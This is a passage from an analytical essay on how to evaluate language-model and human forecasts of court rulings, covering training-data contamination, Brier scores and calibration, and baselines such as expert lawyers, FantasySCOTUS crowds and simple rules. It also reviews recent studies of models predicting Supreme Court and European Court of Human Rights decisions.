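Only Opus 4.1 could have taken a prospective test on this case at every stage. GPT-5.5's training data stops before the ruling, so an evaluator could still use the question retrospectively with search turned off. But that data may include reports of the November argument, so the model's forecast can't fairly be treated as one based only on the briefs. It is unclear whether Gemini 3.6 Flash's training data covers the ruling, because the data ends only weeks afterward and may stop earlier for some subjects. The question can no longer be used to test Opus 5.5 or any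 later model with more recent data.

Once a ruling is published, old and new models can't be fairly compared on that case. If Opus 4.1 had given a 75% chance of a ruling against the tariffs in November 2025, its Brier score would be 0.06. If Opus 5.5 answered 99% today, it would score 0.0001, but nobody could tell whether it was the better forecaster. A fair comparison needs cases that are still pending when both models answer.

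That may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the older model. When Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google's system supplied version 3.6 under the old name. Researchers can then only compare each model's recorded forecasts with those of the same simple rule on cases from that model's time, which gives weaker evidence.

Forecasts recorded before a ruling remain useful after it, which is the main reason to publish them early. A public timestamp is the best proof that the forecaster didn't know the outcome, and it also prevents a developer from releasing only the forecasts that turned out well. However, another model can find and copy forecasts published in plain text. An evaluator can avoid this by posting a hash of the forecasts first and the forecasts themselves after the court rules.

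Testing later models requires a rolling supply of new cases. In the previous section's example, comparing two similar models took about 440 cases. If writing the question and having two readers check the ruling takes 40 minutes per case, that is about 290 hours of work. PACER, the federal courts' records system, charges 10 cents a page up to $3 a document, so three long briefs per case would cost nearly $4,000 in all. The developer may also release another model before the last ruling arrives. Testing many models at once spreads the work and expense, because they can all answer the same questions while the cases are pending.

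### What decided cases are still good for

An evaluator can use decided cases to prepare a prospective test by calculating base rates, trying out resolution criteria and checking that the software reads the model's answers correctly. Developers can also train or adjust a forecasting system on old rulings, as long as they then test it on pending cases.

Decided cases can also reveal a bad forecaster. In Fezzi's audit, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from giving every trial the same base rate, even though it could have seen many of the outcomes. A model that does this badly on decided cases is unlikely to be well calibrated on pending ones. A good score is much harder to interpret, and is best treated as an upper limit on how well the model would do without knowing the rulings.

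## What experts, crowds and simple rules score on the same cases

A model's score means little until rivals have forecast the same cases, because a crude rule may do just as well.

All the forecasts also need to be made at the same stage of the case and from the same documents. Lawyers who forecast a case before oral argument are at a disadvantage against a model that has read the transcript. The table shows the best-known results for the Supreme Court, which come from tests with very different timing.

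| Forecaster | Cases | Latest information used | Winners right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model with six inputs | 68, from the 2002 Term | Before argument | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Individual legal experts | The same 68 | Before argument | 59.1% | 67.9% |
| Rule based on the previous ten terms | About 28,000, from 1816 to 2015 | End of the previous term | 67.5% | 66.2% |
| Random forest | The same 28,000 | Eve of the ruling | 70.2% | 71.9% |
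| Boosted decision trees | 2005 to 2015 | Argument transcript | 74.0% | Not given |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 55, from the 2024 Term | Eve of the ruling | 76.4% | 80% |

### Three simple rules

The simplest rule, always choosing the petitioner, does surprisingly well, with a historical success rate that Feldman puts at 66% or more. But it works only for the modern Court. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) reports that the Court reversed in 63% of cases over 35 recent terms but in only about 40% of cases since 1816. The paper therefore also tests a rule that picks whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten terms.

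A second rule uses the justices' ideology. Martin–Quinn scores place each justice on a scale from liberal to conservative, based on past votes. A simple version of the rule labels the lower court's decision liberal or conservative and predicts that justices on the other side will vote to reverse it. With six conservatives on the Court, the rule predicts that the Court will reverse every liberal decision and affirm every conservative one. It would have wrongly predicted a win for the government in *Chatrie*, the geofence warrant case.

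The third rule counts the questions the justices ask each side at oral argument and predicts that the side asked more will lose, on the theory that justices press hardest on the position they doubt. Raw counts can mislead because some justices talk more than others. If a justice usually directs 60% of her questions to the petitioner, a 60% share in one case doesn't help predict her vote, but an 80% share might. Feldman's analysis of the 56 signed decisions and 495 votes from the 2025 Term therefore includes measures adjusted for each justice and plain counts of words and speaking turns. It compares these measures with ideology scores, combinations of the two, and the petitioner rule.

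Oral arguments vary in how much they reveal about a decision. In Feldman's examples, the justices' questions in *Louisiana v. Callais* correctly suggested that the conservative majority would weaken the Voting Rights Act. In *Trump v. Barbara*, on birthright citizenship, the questions indicated that the president would lose, but not which justices would join the majority.

Feldman also warns against confusing votes with winners. If a rule predicts a 6–3 win for the respondent but two of those six justices vote for the petitioner, the rule gets seven of nine votes right and the winner wrong. The petitioner rule was better at picking winners than votes. In the 35 terms when the Court reversed in 63% of cases, only 57% of the individual votes were to reverse. An evaluator should compare forecasters on both votes and winners.

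### Lawyers against a six-variable model

The best-known contest between lawyers and a statistical model covered the Supreme Court's 2002 Term. Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *The supreme court forecasting project*, collected predictions from the lawyers and the model before each oral argument. The same team describes the design and results more briefly in Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*.

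The model learned from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. It used six facts about each case:

- the federal circuit it came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner
- the type of respondent
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

From these facts, the researchers built decision trees, which make predictions through a series of simple questions. Two trees checked whether the case was likely to be unanimous. If it was not, nine more each predicted one justice's vote. Justice O'Connor's tree, for example, first checked whether the lower court's ruling was liberal and, if so, predicted that she would vote to reverse it. Two disputes over affirmative action at the University of Michigan, *Grutter* and *Gratz*, had identical inputs, so the tree gave the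 same answer for both. She voted to uphold the law school's policy and to strike down the undergraduate one, so the tree was right in only one of the cases.

The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. They predicted cases in their own fields without consulting each other. The researchers gave them the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, and let them read anything else they liked.

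The model picked the winner in 51 of 68 cases, or 75%. The experts were right in 101 of 171 predictions, or 59%, which is worse than the petitioner rule's usual record. Taking the majority view of the experts on each case raised their score to 66% (40 of 61) with seven ties excluded, or left it at 59% with ties counted as wrong. The model's lead over the pooled experts could easily be luck. Its lead over individual experts seems less likely to be (*p* = 0.025), but that calculation treats two or three experts' opinions of the same case as independent.

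The experts predicted the justices' votes slightly better than the model did, but were worse at predicting which side would win. Martin and colleagues attribute this largely to Justice O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote in close cases and whom the experts found harder to predict than any other justice. The experts did better than the model in eight cases about the powers of courts. In one of these, *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, all three experts correctly predicted a 9–0 affirmance, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The narrow questions in such cases probably depended on the wording of a statute, which the model's six inputs did not cover.

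The contest was prospective, but because of a programming error, the forecasts the team first posted for the model were not the ones its trees produced. The team later replaced them with the correct forecasts. The team had built the trees from earlier cases, so the correction didn't necessarily favour the model, but the first posting can't be used to prove what the model predicted.

One term is also a small sample. With petitioners winning 66% of the time, always choosing the petitioner would have been right in about 45 of the 68 cases, and a forecaster could beat that rule by six cases by chance.

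### Larger tests of statistical models

Katz and colleagues tested a random forest on nearly two centuries of cases. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different sample of the data. Before each term, they updated the model using only data from earlier terms.

The random forest beat the ten-term rule by 2.7 percentage points, or one or two cases in a modern term of 60. The real advantage may be a little larger, because the researchers chose ten terms for their near-best results on the same data, which favoured the rule. But under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005, the model did worse than before relative to both the ten-term rule and a rule of always predicting reversal. An evaluator testing a language model today should not treat 70% as the standard to beat.

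The 70% applies to forecasts made at the last moment, because one of the model's inputs was the time between argument and decision, which isn't final until the Court rules. This input is useful because the quickest decisions are nearly always unanimous.

Boosted decision trees picked the winner in 74% of cases from 2005 to 2015, compared with about 68% for the petitioner rule. That is about five more cases in a term of 80. The inputs included 55 measures taken from the oral arguments. Without them, the trees scored more than seven percentage points below the petitioner rule. With only those measures, they reached 72.5%.

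The researchers measured the trees' 74% accuracy by tenfold cross-validation. They divided the cases at random into ten groups, trained the trees on nine, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. When the trees predicted a case from 2008, they had therefore already been trained on cases decided as late as 2015. They could learn from how a justice voted years afterwards, or from a later case that applied the 2008 ruling. A real forecaster in 2008 had none of this information. The fair method is to train on terms up to 2007, predict the next one, and then move forward a year. The 74% probably overstates how accurate the trees would be on pending cases, though by how much is unclear.

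### The FantasySCOTUS crowd

Josh Blackman, a law professor, launched FantasySCOTUS in 2009, a league where anyone could predict the justices' votes. Players earn ten points for each vote they predict correctly and can change their predictions until the ruling.

*FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* (2011), on Josh Blackman's blog, reports that the crowd got 11 of the term's last 14 cases right, or 79%. Tom Goldstein of SCOTUSblog, an expert, predicted 12 of those cases and got nine right, or 75%.

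The largest study of the league is Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*. It covers 425 cases from six terms and 636,859 predicted votes by 7,284 people. The researchers kept each player's last prediction before the decision and tried more than 275,000 ways of combining them. Some methods counted everyone equally, while others used only players with enough experience or a good record in earlier cases.

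The best of the 275,000 combinations picked the winner in 80.8% of cases. Each combination used only information from before the ruling, but nobody could have known in advance which would score highest, so 80.8% overstates what a crowd chosen beforehand would have scored. The figure also excludes cases that the parties settled or the Court dismissed, although some had drawn thousands of predictions. A language model's forecasts for pending cases have to allow for those outcomes.

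The crowd's membership also changed from term to term. Only six people took part in all six terms, and the average player stayed for barely more than one. The number of players fell from 1,951 in the 2013 Term to 621 in the 2016 Term.

The crowd picked the winner in 81% of cases in the 2021 Term and 75% in the 2022 Term, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022*. It scored 83% in the 2023 Term and 76% in the 2024 Term, according to the same blog's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). With fewer than 60 cases a term, chance alone could produce swings of this size. In the blog's *Justice Alito*, Blackman suggests that the Court has become more predictable because fewer votes are in doubt, but these four scores show no upward trend.

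The league's top player is a bad benchmark because nobody knows at the start of a term who that player will be. The winner for the 2024 Term scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, which means the player predicted 484 of 495 votes correctly. An evaluator can instead choose a benchmark in advance, such as the previous year's ten best players.

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, writes that human crowds have consistently outperformed algorithms at this task, then presents a language model as a challenger. Crowds do score higher than the older statistical models, but their members could hear the argument, read the commentary and wait until the last day to predict. Nobody has shown how much of the lead would remain if crowds and models both had to predict before the argument.

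### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

Trial courts handle far more lawsuits than the Supreme Court, and the lawyers involved are the ones who most often forecast the results. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked lawyers from 44 states to choose a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer stated the minimum result that would count as a win and the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers later checked the outcomes of 481 cases, of which 59% had settled and 31% had gone to trial.

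On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of achieving their goals, and 57% did. The errors were larger at both ends of the scale. The 65 least confident lawyers gave an average probability of 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Those who said between 46% and 65% succeeded about as often as they predicted. Lawyers who gave 86% or more reached their goals only about 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. A lawyer who always says 90% and succeeds 70% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the same as for always answering 50%.

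Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as the rest, and asking lawyers to list reasons they might fail did not change their average confidence. The side they represented mattered more. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs and civil defendants both put their chance of success at 65% on average, but plaintiffs' lawyers succeeded 52% of the time and defendants' lawyers 63%.

The study also shows why forecasters should not resolve their own questions. When the researchers asked the lawyers afterwards whether they had achieved their goals, 66% said yes, which would have made them seem slightly underconfident. Measured against the goals they had originally stated, only 57% had succeeded.

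The analysis left out 331 of the 859 lawyers who gave a forecast because their trials had been postponed beyond the end of the study. The results therefore describe only cases that finished before the study ended, and any test with a closing date has a similar limitation.

*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examined lawyers' judgment through the settlement offers they and their clients refused in 2,054 California civil cases that went to trial or arbitration. It counted an error whenever a side did no better than the last offer it had refused. Plaintiffs made this error in 61% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants made it in 24%, but at an average cost of $1.14 million. Three earlier studies had found similar error rates.

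Plaintiffs did not necessarily overestimate their chances in the 61% of cases where refusing a settlement turned out badly. Suppose a plaintiff refuses $50,000 because there is a 20% chance of winning $1 million at trial and otherwise nothing. The plaintiff will regret the refusal four times out of five, but going to trial is worth $200,000 on average, and the 20% estimate may be exactly right. Kiser and colleagues measured how decisions turned out and never asked for a probability. They also studied only cases in which bargaining had failed, where misjudgments are probably more common than in lawsuits in general.

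### Why accuracy can't show calibration

Of these studies, only the one by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked people for probabilities. The experts in 2002 had to choose "affirm" or "reverse", and FantasySCOTUS players do much the same for each justice. Forecasters with the same accuracy can differ in calibration. Suppose two forecasters each pick the right winner in 75% of cases. One always gives the chosen side a 75% chance, which is perfectly calibrated, and gets a Brier score of 0.19. The other always says 99%, which is badly overconfident, and gets 0.25.

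The share of a crowd that picks one side shouldn't be read as a probability. If every player thinks the petitioner has a 60% chance of winning, every player who wants points will pick the petitioner, and the crowd will be unanimous. Treating that as a 100% forecast would overstate the players' confidence. An evaluator could correct for this by checking how often the Court reversed in past cases where, say, 80% to 90% of players expected it to.

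Simple rules are easier to convert into probabilities. The petitioner rule becomes a forecast of 66% for the petitioner in every case. For the question-counting rule, the evaluator uses how often the side that was asked more questions lost in earlier terms. Human forecasters in a new test should give probabilities when they make their predictions, because nobody can recover them later from a list of picks.

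### Which rival suits which case

The most useful rival depends on the court and on who has the information.

| Kind of case | Simple rule | Human rival |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court merits case, before argument | Petitioner's recent win rate, or a model based on ideology | Specialists in that area of law |
| The same case, after argument | Win rate adjusted for the questions to each side | FantasySCOTUS players, or specialists with the transcript |
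| Petition for Supreme Court review | Grant rate for that type of petition | Lawyers who regularly file petitions |
| Ordinary federal appeal | That court's reversal rate for similar appeals | Appellate lawyers with no stake in the case |
| Motion in a trial court | Past rulings on the same kind of motion | Neutral litigators in that field |
| New lawsuit | Rates of settlement, plaintiff wins and losses | Neutral lawyers with the same filings |
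| Agency decision | The agency's own record on similar applications | Specialists who follow that agency |

Where a well-traded contract on a case's outcome exists, its price can serve as another comparison. The lawyers in a case know things that never reach the docket, such as how a witness is likely to perform or what the other side has offered, so if they beat the model, that may show only that they had more information. They also want to win, which may bias their forecasts. A neutral lawyer who reads the same filings as the model is a fairer comparison.

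The evaluator should apply the simple rule to every question, since this takes almost no work once the evaluator has the past rulings. But if three lawyers each spent an hour on each of 440 appeals, the number in the earlier example comparing two similar models, the work would take 1,320 hours. The evaluator can instead give the lawyers a random sample of perhaps 60 appeals and compare their scores with the model's on the same 60. A sample that small is enough to detect only a large difference, but choosing it at random prevents anyone from picking the cases on which the model looks best.

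## What language models have scored, and what the scores reflect

Language models can pick the winner in about four out of five Supreme Court cases, roughly as often as the FantasySCOTUS crowd. There is much less evidence about whether their probabilities are calibrated, and the clearest figures come from cases that courts had already decided.

### A model trained on the justices' votes

Stiglitz started with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024, and trained it further on nearly a thousand cases from the 2010 to 2023 Terms. Other language models first condensed each case's lower-court decision, briefs and argument transcript into a file. The file included details such as the legal stakes and how often each justice questioned each side, but no outside commentary. The trained model used this file to estimate the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. A simulation then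 drew the nine votes 10,000 times, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together. The forecast for the case was the share of draws with a majority for reversal.

The test covered 56 cases from the 2024 Term. Stiglitz also re-ran two older statistical models, with some changes, on the same term.

| Forecaster | Winners right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| The same model, trained without oral arguments | 71% | 70% |
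| Random forest of Katz and colleagues | 75% | 68% |
| Decision trees of Ruger and colleagues | 72% | 68% |
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 80% |

The model picked 46 winners, while the rule of always answering "reverse" would have picked 41. The model departed from that rule in nine cases, predicting that the Court would affirm, and was right in seven of them. A model with no real advantage over the rule would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The model's lead over the crowd was smaller, at 44 winners to 42 in the 54 cases that Stiglitz breaks down by the justices' vote. The crowd was better at predicting individual votes, but its members could wait until just before the ruling, while the model had to answer as soon as the argument ended.

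Without the oral arguments, the model picked 40 winners, one fewer than the rule of always picking the petitioner, even though it was trained for this one task. Adding the arguments raised its accuracy on Justice Gorsuch's votes from about 55% to 70%, and by at least ten points for Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, but barely changed it for Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh.

### Was Stiglitz's model calibrated?

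The model's Brier score was 0.16 on cases and 0.17 on votes. Stiglitz compares the score on votes with 0.35, a very weak baseline that comes from giving every vote a 100% chance of reversal. Giving petitioners a 66% chance of winning every case, their historical success rate, would have scored 0.20. The model's skill score against that forecast is about 0.2, meaning its Brier score was about a fifth lower.

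The binned calibration error was 0.058 on votes, with ten bins, and 0.09 on cases, with three. Both are close to what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. Such a model would average an error of about 0.045 on 501 independent votes spread evenly over ten bins, and more here because forecasts for votes in the same case tend to be wrong together. On 56 cases in three bins, it would average roughly 0.07. The model's average forecast of reversal was about 65%, and the Court reversed in 73% of the cases. That eight-point gap has a standard error of six points, so it could also be due to chance.

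Stiglitz's description of the model as well calibrated is therefore plausible, but 56 cases were too few to reveal a moderate error. The model was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident, which is some evidence against good calibration, because a calibrated model should sometimes be wrong at that level. Stiglitz presents the same result as a sign of self-knowledge. Stiglitz also reports that the forecasts fit a bell curve with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 15 points, which would put about 14 cases above 75%. A calibrated model would get two or three of those wrong on average, so this one was either slightly underconfident or lucky.

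Llama 3.1 came out before the 2024 Term began, so it can't have memorised the rulings. But other language models, which Stiglitz identifies only as "frontier LLMs", prepared the case files. If one of them had learned a case's result in training, its account of the legal stakes might have favoured the winning argument. Preparing the files again with a model that predates the rulings would rule this out. Stiglitz has also been posting forecasts for the 2025 Term on a public research log, Reasonable Machines, which makes that term a prospective test.

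### Models used without special training

General-purpose models may do about as well without further training. Stiglitz, Amit Haim and colleagues, in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026), gave several such models prompts about cases from the 2023 Term, and the models picked the winner in 76% to 82% of them. The crowd scored 83% that term. But the Court finished deciding those cases by early July 2024, and any model whose training data runs past that date could have seen every ruling. A score of 82% from such a model is therefore an upper limit on its forecasting ability.

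*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had a different purpose, but its results show how much memory could contribute to a model's score. The study tested ten recent models on 110 divided Supreme Court cases decided by June 2025, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. The models received a summary of the facts and the central yes-or-no question, but no briefs or argument transcript. They gave the Court's answer 91% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 5 gave it 97% of the time. By comparison, Stiglitz's model picked the winner 77% of the time in the 31 divided cases of the 2024 Term, and the crowd did so 71% of the time. The newer models most likely scored higher because they remembered the rulings, although the fact summaries, which came from the website Oyez, may also have contained hints.

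*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) avoids much of this problem. Stillwell and Harrington tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 Term. All four models came out before that term opened in October 2025, so their training data cannot include its rulings. A web search could still have supplied a ruling issued before the model answered. Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but that the usual measures exaggerated their ability.

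The Economist publishes forecasts of pending cases from its SCOTUSbot, which imitates each justice using that justice's votes, speeches and writings. In *Our prediction for how SCOTUS will rule on birthright citizenship* (2026), the bot predicted that the administration would lose *Trump v. Barbara* 5–4 or 6–3. The article appeared the day after the argument, but the forecast was based on the briefs. By late May, the forecast was an 8–1 loss, according to The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026). The bot also predicted that the president would lose *Trump v. Cook*, over the removal of a Federal Reserve governor, 7–2 or 6–3. Robin's *How to read the Supreme Court* lists birthright citizenship and the independence of the Federal Reserve among the president's defeats that term, so the bot correctly predicted the winner of both cases.

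Two correct picks are weak evidence, particularly as most legal scholars already expected the administration to lose *Barbara*. The bot also predicts votes rather than probabilities, which is a bigger obstacle to measuring its calibration. A predicted vote of 5–4 could reflect high confidence in all five votes or low confidence in every one. The three products in the *Chatrie* test had the same limitation. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited people to compete with the bot on some of the term's most prominent cases. Human forecasters there give probabilities, so a fair contest would require the bot to give them too.

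### How far ideology explains the scores

Stillwell and Harrington attribute much of the models' accuracy on individual votes to the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than to any analysis of the case. Suppose a forecaster reads no briefs and always predicts that the six conservative justices will vote one way and the three liberals the other. If the Court splits along those lines, all nine predictions are right. If it instead rules unanimously for the conservatives' preferred side, the forecaster has misread the case but still gets six of the nine votes and the winner right. Over an equal mix of these two kinds of case, the forecaster would score 83% on votes and 100% on winners.

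The models also predicted too many ideologically divided decisions. Stillwell and Harrington found this especially in politically charged cases that the Court later resolved on narrow, often technical grounds. This error could affect a large share of the docket. Of the 54 cases in Stiglitz's breakdown of the 2024 Term, 23 were unanimous and only nine were 6–3.

A calibration test can reveal this mistake, which an accuracy score does not show. The evaluator asks the model for the probability that each decision will be unanimous, then compares the average answer with the share of decisions that are unanimous. If the model's answers average 20% and the justices agree in 43% of cases, it has overestimated how often they divide, even if it picked most of the winners. The evaluator can also turn the ideological rule from the previous section into probabilities and report how much the model improves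 on it. Only that improvement is evidence that the model learned something from the case itself.

Ideology explains only part of these scores. Stiglitz found that the model predicted 86% of the votes of the two most liberal justices, Sotomayor and Jackson, but only 67% of Justice Alito's and 70% of Justice Thomas's, although those two are the most conservative. In *Thompson v. United States*, for example, a man appealed his conviction for making false statements to a bank regulator. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, but both voted to reverse because the law prohibits false statements but not misleading ones. Stiglitz suggests that the model had learned their general lack of sympathy for defendants and given too little weight to their attention to a statute's exact words. The improvement from oral argument also suggests that the model used some information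 specific to each case.

Stiglitz's model predicted the winner in 90% of the cases decided in June but only 67% of those decided from March to May. The divisive cases released in June tend to split the justices along familiar lines. A test that ended in May would have made the model look less accurate. A test limited to famous cases, as most public contests are, could overstate its accuracy on the rest of the docket.

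### Calibration at the European Court of Human Rights

The most detailed calibration figures for general-purpose models on court cases come from *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), which used 1,000 decided cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to predict whether the court had found at least one violation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of 200 of the cases, half with a violation and half without, and estimated the probability of a violation in each.

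| Measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| Binned calibration error, ten bins | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| AUC, where 0.5 is guessing | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Always answering 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25 on this sample. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average binned error of about 0.07 on 200 cases in ten bins, so errors of 0.16 and 0.21 are too large to be due to chance. Saka describes Claude as mildly overconfident. Neither model was clearly better at ranking the cases than a simple statistical method based on word counts, which had an AUC of 0.84.

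The errors may be weak evidence of how well calibrated the models would be on pending applications. The facts came from the Court's judgments, and the models might have memorized some of the results. The prompt also included instructions to use the full range from 0 to 1 and to avoid clustering answers around 0.5, which encourages overconfidence.

Another problem is that the Court found a violation in 89.8% of the full set of 1,000 cases, but in only half of the 200 that the models read. If the facts of a case favour neither side, the right forecast is about 90% in the full set and 50% in the sample. A model that had correctly learned how often the Court finds violations would therefore look badly overconfident in this test. Balancing a sample makes it easier to measure whether a model can tell violations from non-violations, but it distorts the model's measured calibration unless the prompt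 states the new base rate.

Saka also tested a method that some legal-technology products promote for combining evidence. The models estimated the probability of a violation from each paragraph of the facts separately. The method started from the 89.8% base rate and adjusted the odds for each paragraph in turn, and a further step combined the estimates in another way. This raised the binned error to about 0.46 for both models, while averaging the same estimates kept it at 0.16 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-5.5.

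The formula for the odds shows what went wrong. For a paragraph with score *p*, it multiplies the odds of a violation by

(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (0.102 / 0.898)

A paragraph that favours neither side, with a score of 50%, should not change the forecast, but the formula as printed multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.11. A forecast that starts at 90% falls to 50% after one such paragraph, 10% after two and about 1% after three, and a typical case has more than 20 paragraphs. Saka writes that the base rate pulled the forecasts towards a violation, which is the opposite of what the printed formula does with neutral evidence. Whichever way the forecasts moved, the mistake was to combine scores from one setting with a base rate from another. The formula also treats the paragraphs as independent evidence, although they describe the same events.

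### General forecasting questions

Tests on questions from many subjects are much larger than any test on court cases, and their results are mixed. In 2025, Lu tested models on 464 questions from Metaculus and found that the best ones appeared to beat the human crowd's Brier score but were clearly worse than expert forecasters. *AIA Forecaster*, published the same year, describes a system that searches the news and reconciles several forecasts of the same event. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market price on questions from heavily traded prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, so the system had found some information that traders had missed.

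In their Polymarket study, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models only the question, with no search results or price. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models beat the base rate's Brier score of about 0.216 by only 0.024 to 0.033, a skill score of 0.11 to 0.15. Newer versions did no better, and Opus 4.6 was 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1. Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with market prices, so we can't tell from the study how much better the models could have done. They also cite a 2025 test by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions and mostly did worse than the base rate.

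All of these results are from models that their developers have since replaced. The newest model in the Polymarket study dates from December 2025. The results may understate what the models of late 2026 can do, especially with access to search.

Different models also tend to err on the same questions. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between models' squared errors on questions that resolved after June 2025. Four models that all give a forecast of 80% are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent forecasts of 80%. The same caution applies to a court test that reports agreement among models as a sign of confidence.

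None of these results includes a separate score for legal questions. The Polymarket study has nine categories, from weather to geopolitics, but none for law. Its court cases would presumably be in politics, which has 64 of the later questions, or in the residual category, which has 745 (half of them). Any benchmark that stores the text of its questions could easily include a separate legal score, though it might have too few court cases for the score to mean much.

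### Does calibration carry over between subjects?

A model that forecasts elections or share prices well might not forecast appeals well. In the Polymarket study, Opus 4.1's Brier score was 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, a much larger difference than any between the Claude models overall. Geopolitics was Opus 4.1's best category of reasonable size but Opus 4.6's worst, at 0.229. These figures are uncertain because only 34 of the questions were about geopolitics, and Brier scores don't measure calibration alone. Still, they give no reason to assume that results on one subject apply to another.

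A stronger reason to expect trouble in law is that base rates differ so much between courts. Stiglitz found that the model tended to predict reversal when there were only weak signs of how a case would come out, and it got only one of the six unanimous affirmances right. That habit is sensible at the Supreme Court, but it would often be wrong in the federal appeals courts, where the reversal rate is 7.9%.

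The size of the error is easy to calculate if the evidence is equally informative in both courts. The forecast for the new court then follows from

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose a model gives an appellant a 70% chance at the Supreme Court, where the base rate is 66%. The evidence has raised the odds from 1.94 to 2.33, a factor of only 1.2. In an ordinary appeal, where the base rate is about 8% (odds of 0.086), the same factor gives a probability of about 9%. A model that is perfectly calibrated in one court could therefore be wrong by 60 points in the other if it used the same reasoning.

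Recalibration, which adjusts a model's forecasts to match past outcomes, still requires evidence from the court whose cases are being forecast. Saka found that adjusting a single parameter eliminated nearly all of the calibration gap in the combined forecasts. But an adjustment learned from a human rights court's judgments reflects how often that court finds violations and how the model reads that kind of document. An evaluator should fit any adjustment on earlier cases from the court in question and test it on later ones.

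Calibration might also differ between areas of law within one court. Stiglitz's model picked the winner in 92% of the twelve cases about judicial power but only 60% of the ten about criminal procedure. Both groups are far too small to check the model's probabilities. A model can be less accurate in one area and still be calibrated there, provided its forecasts are closer to 50%.

### Predicting a court and being right about the law

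A model may forecast a ruling correctly without having a sound legal argument for it. Whether that matters depends partly on what law is. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that the law is simply a prophecy of what courts will do. On that view, a client with perfect forecasts would need to know nothing else about the law. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this describes the law as an outside observer sees it. People who accept a legal system also use its rules to guide their own conduct, and a judge can't decide a case by predicting their own decision.

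A dissenting justice has the same briefs and precedents as the majority but reaches the opposite conclusion. If a model predicts that the dissenters will lose, its forecast is correct, but this does not show that their argument is wrong.

Zheng and colleagues tried to test legal reasoning separately from the result. For each case, they gave the models a profile of an unnamed justice's legal philosophy, based on the justice's earlier opinions. The profile covered 14 contrasts, such as whether the justice believes that law depends on morality. The models then predicted how that justice would answer the case's central question. They were right 83% of the time when the justice had written for the majority and 41% when the justice had dissented. Their overall accuracy was 62%, compared with the 50% they would have scored by always giving the same answer, because each case appeared once from each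 side.

The profiles had some effect, because without one the models gave the dissenters' answer only 9% of the time. But Zheng and colleagues are too generous in seeing strong potential for models to apply legal philosophy as lawyers do. Even with a profile that should have led them to the dissent, the models gave the Court's answer in most cases, as one would expect if they remembered the result and had difficulty setting it aside. Repeating the test on pending cases would help to distinguish applying a legal philosophy from remembering the result.

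The forecasts don't fully support the legal conclusions Stiglitz draws from them. Most are near or a little above 50%, and few are near 0% or 100%. Stiglitz takes this as support for Priest and Klein's theory that the cases parties fight to the end are the close ones. But forecasts in the middle of the range can mean that the cases were close or that the model knew little about them. A model that always answered 66% would also be well calibrated, even if the lawyers involved could tell for certain who would win each case.

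The same objection applies to Stiglitz's proposal to use predictability to measure how clearly an area of law guides people. Removing the oral arguments lowered the model's accuracy by 11 points without making the law any less clear. This drop suggests that a low score in some area could well reflect a model's own weaknesses, a possibility Stiglitz accepts but considers unlikely for large models.

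### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast of a lawsuit can change what the parties do. In the earlier example of Priest and Klein's theory, Harlan and Corvid went to trial because Harlan put its chance of winning at 70% and Corvid put it at 40%, a gap above the 20-point threshold. Suppose both had first read a model's forecast of 55% and moved halfway towards it. Harlan's estimate would have fallen to 62.5% and Corvid's would have risen to 47.5%, and with a gap of 15 points they would have settled. The question "Will Harlan win at trial?" would then have resolved "no" or never resolved, partly because of the published forecast.

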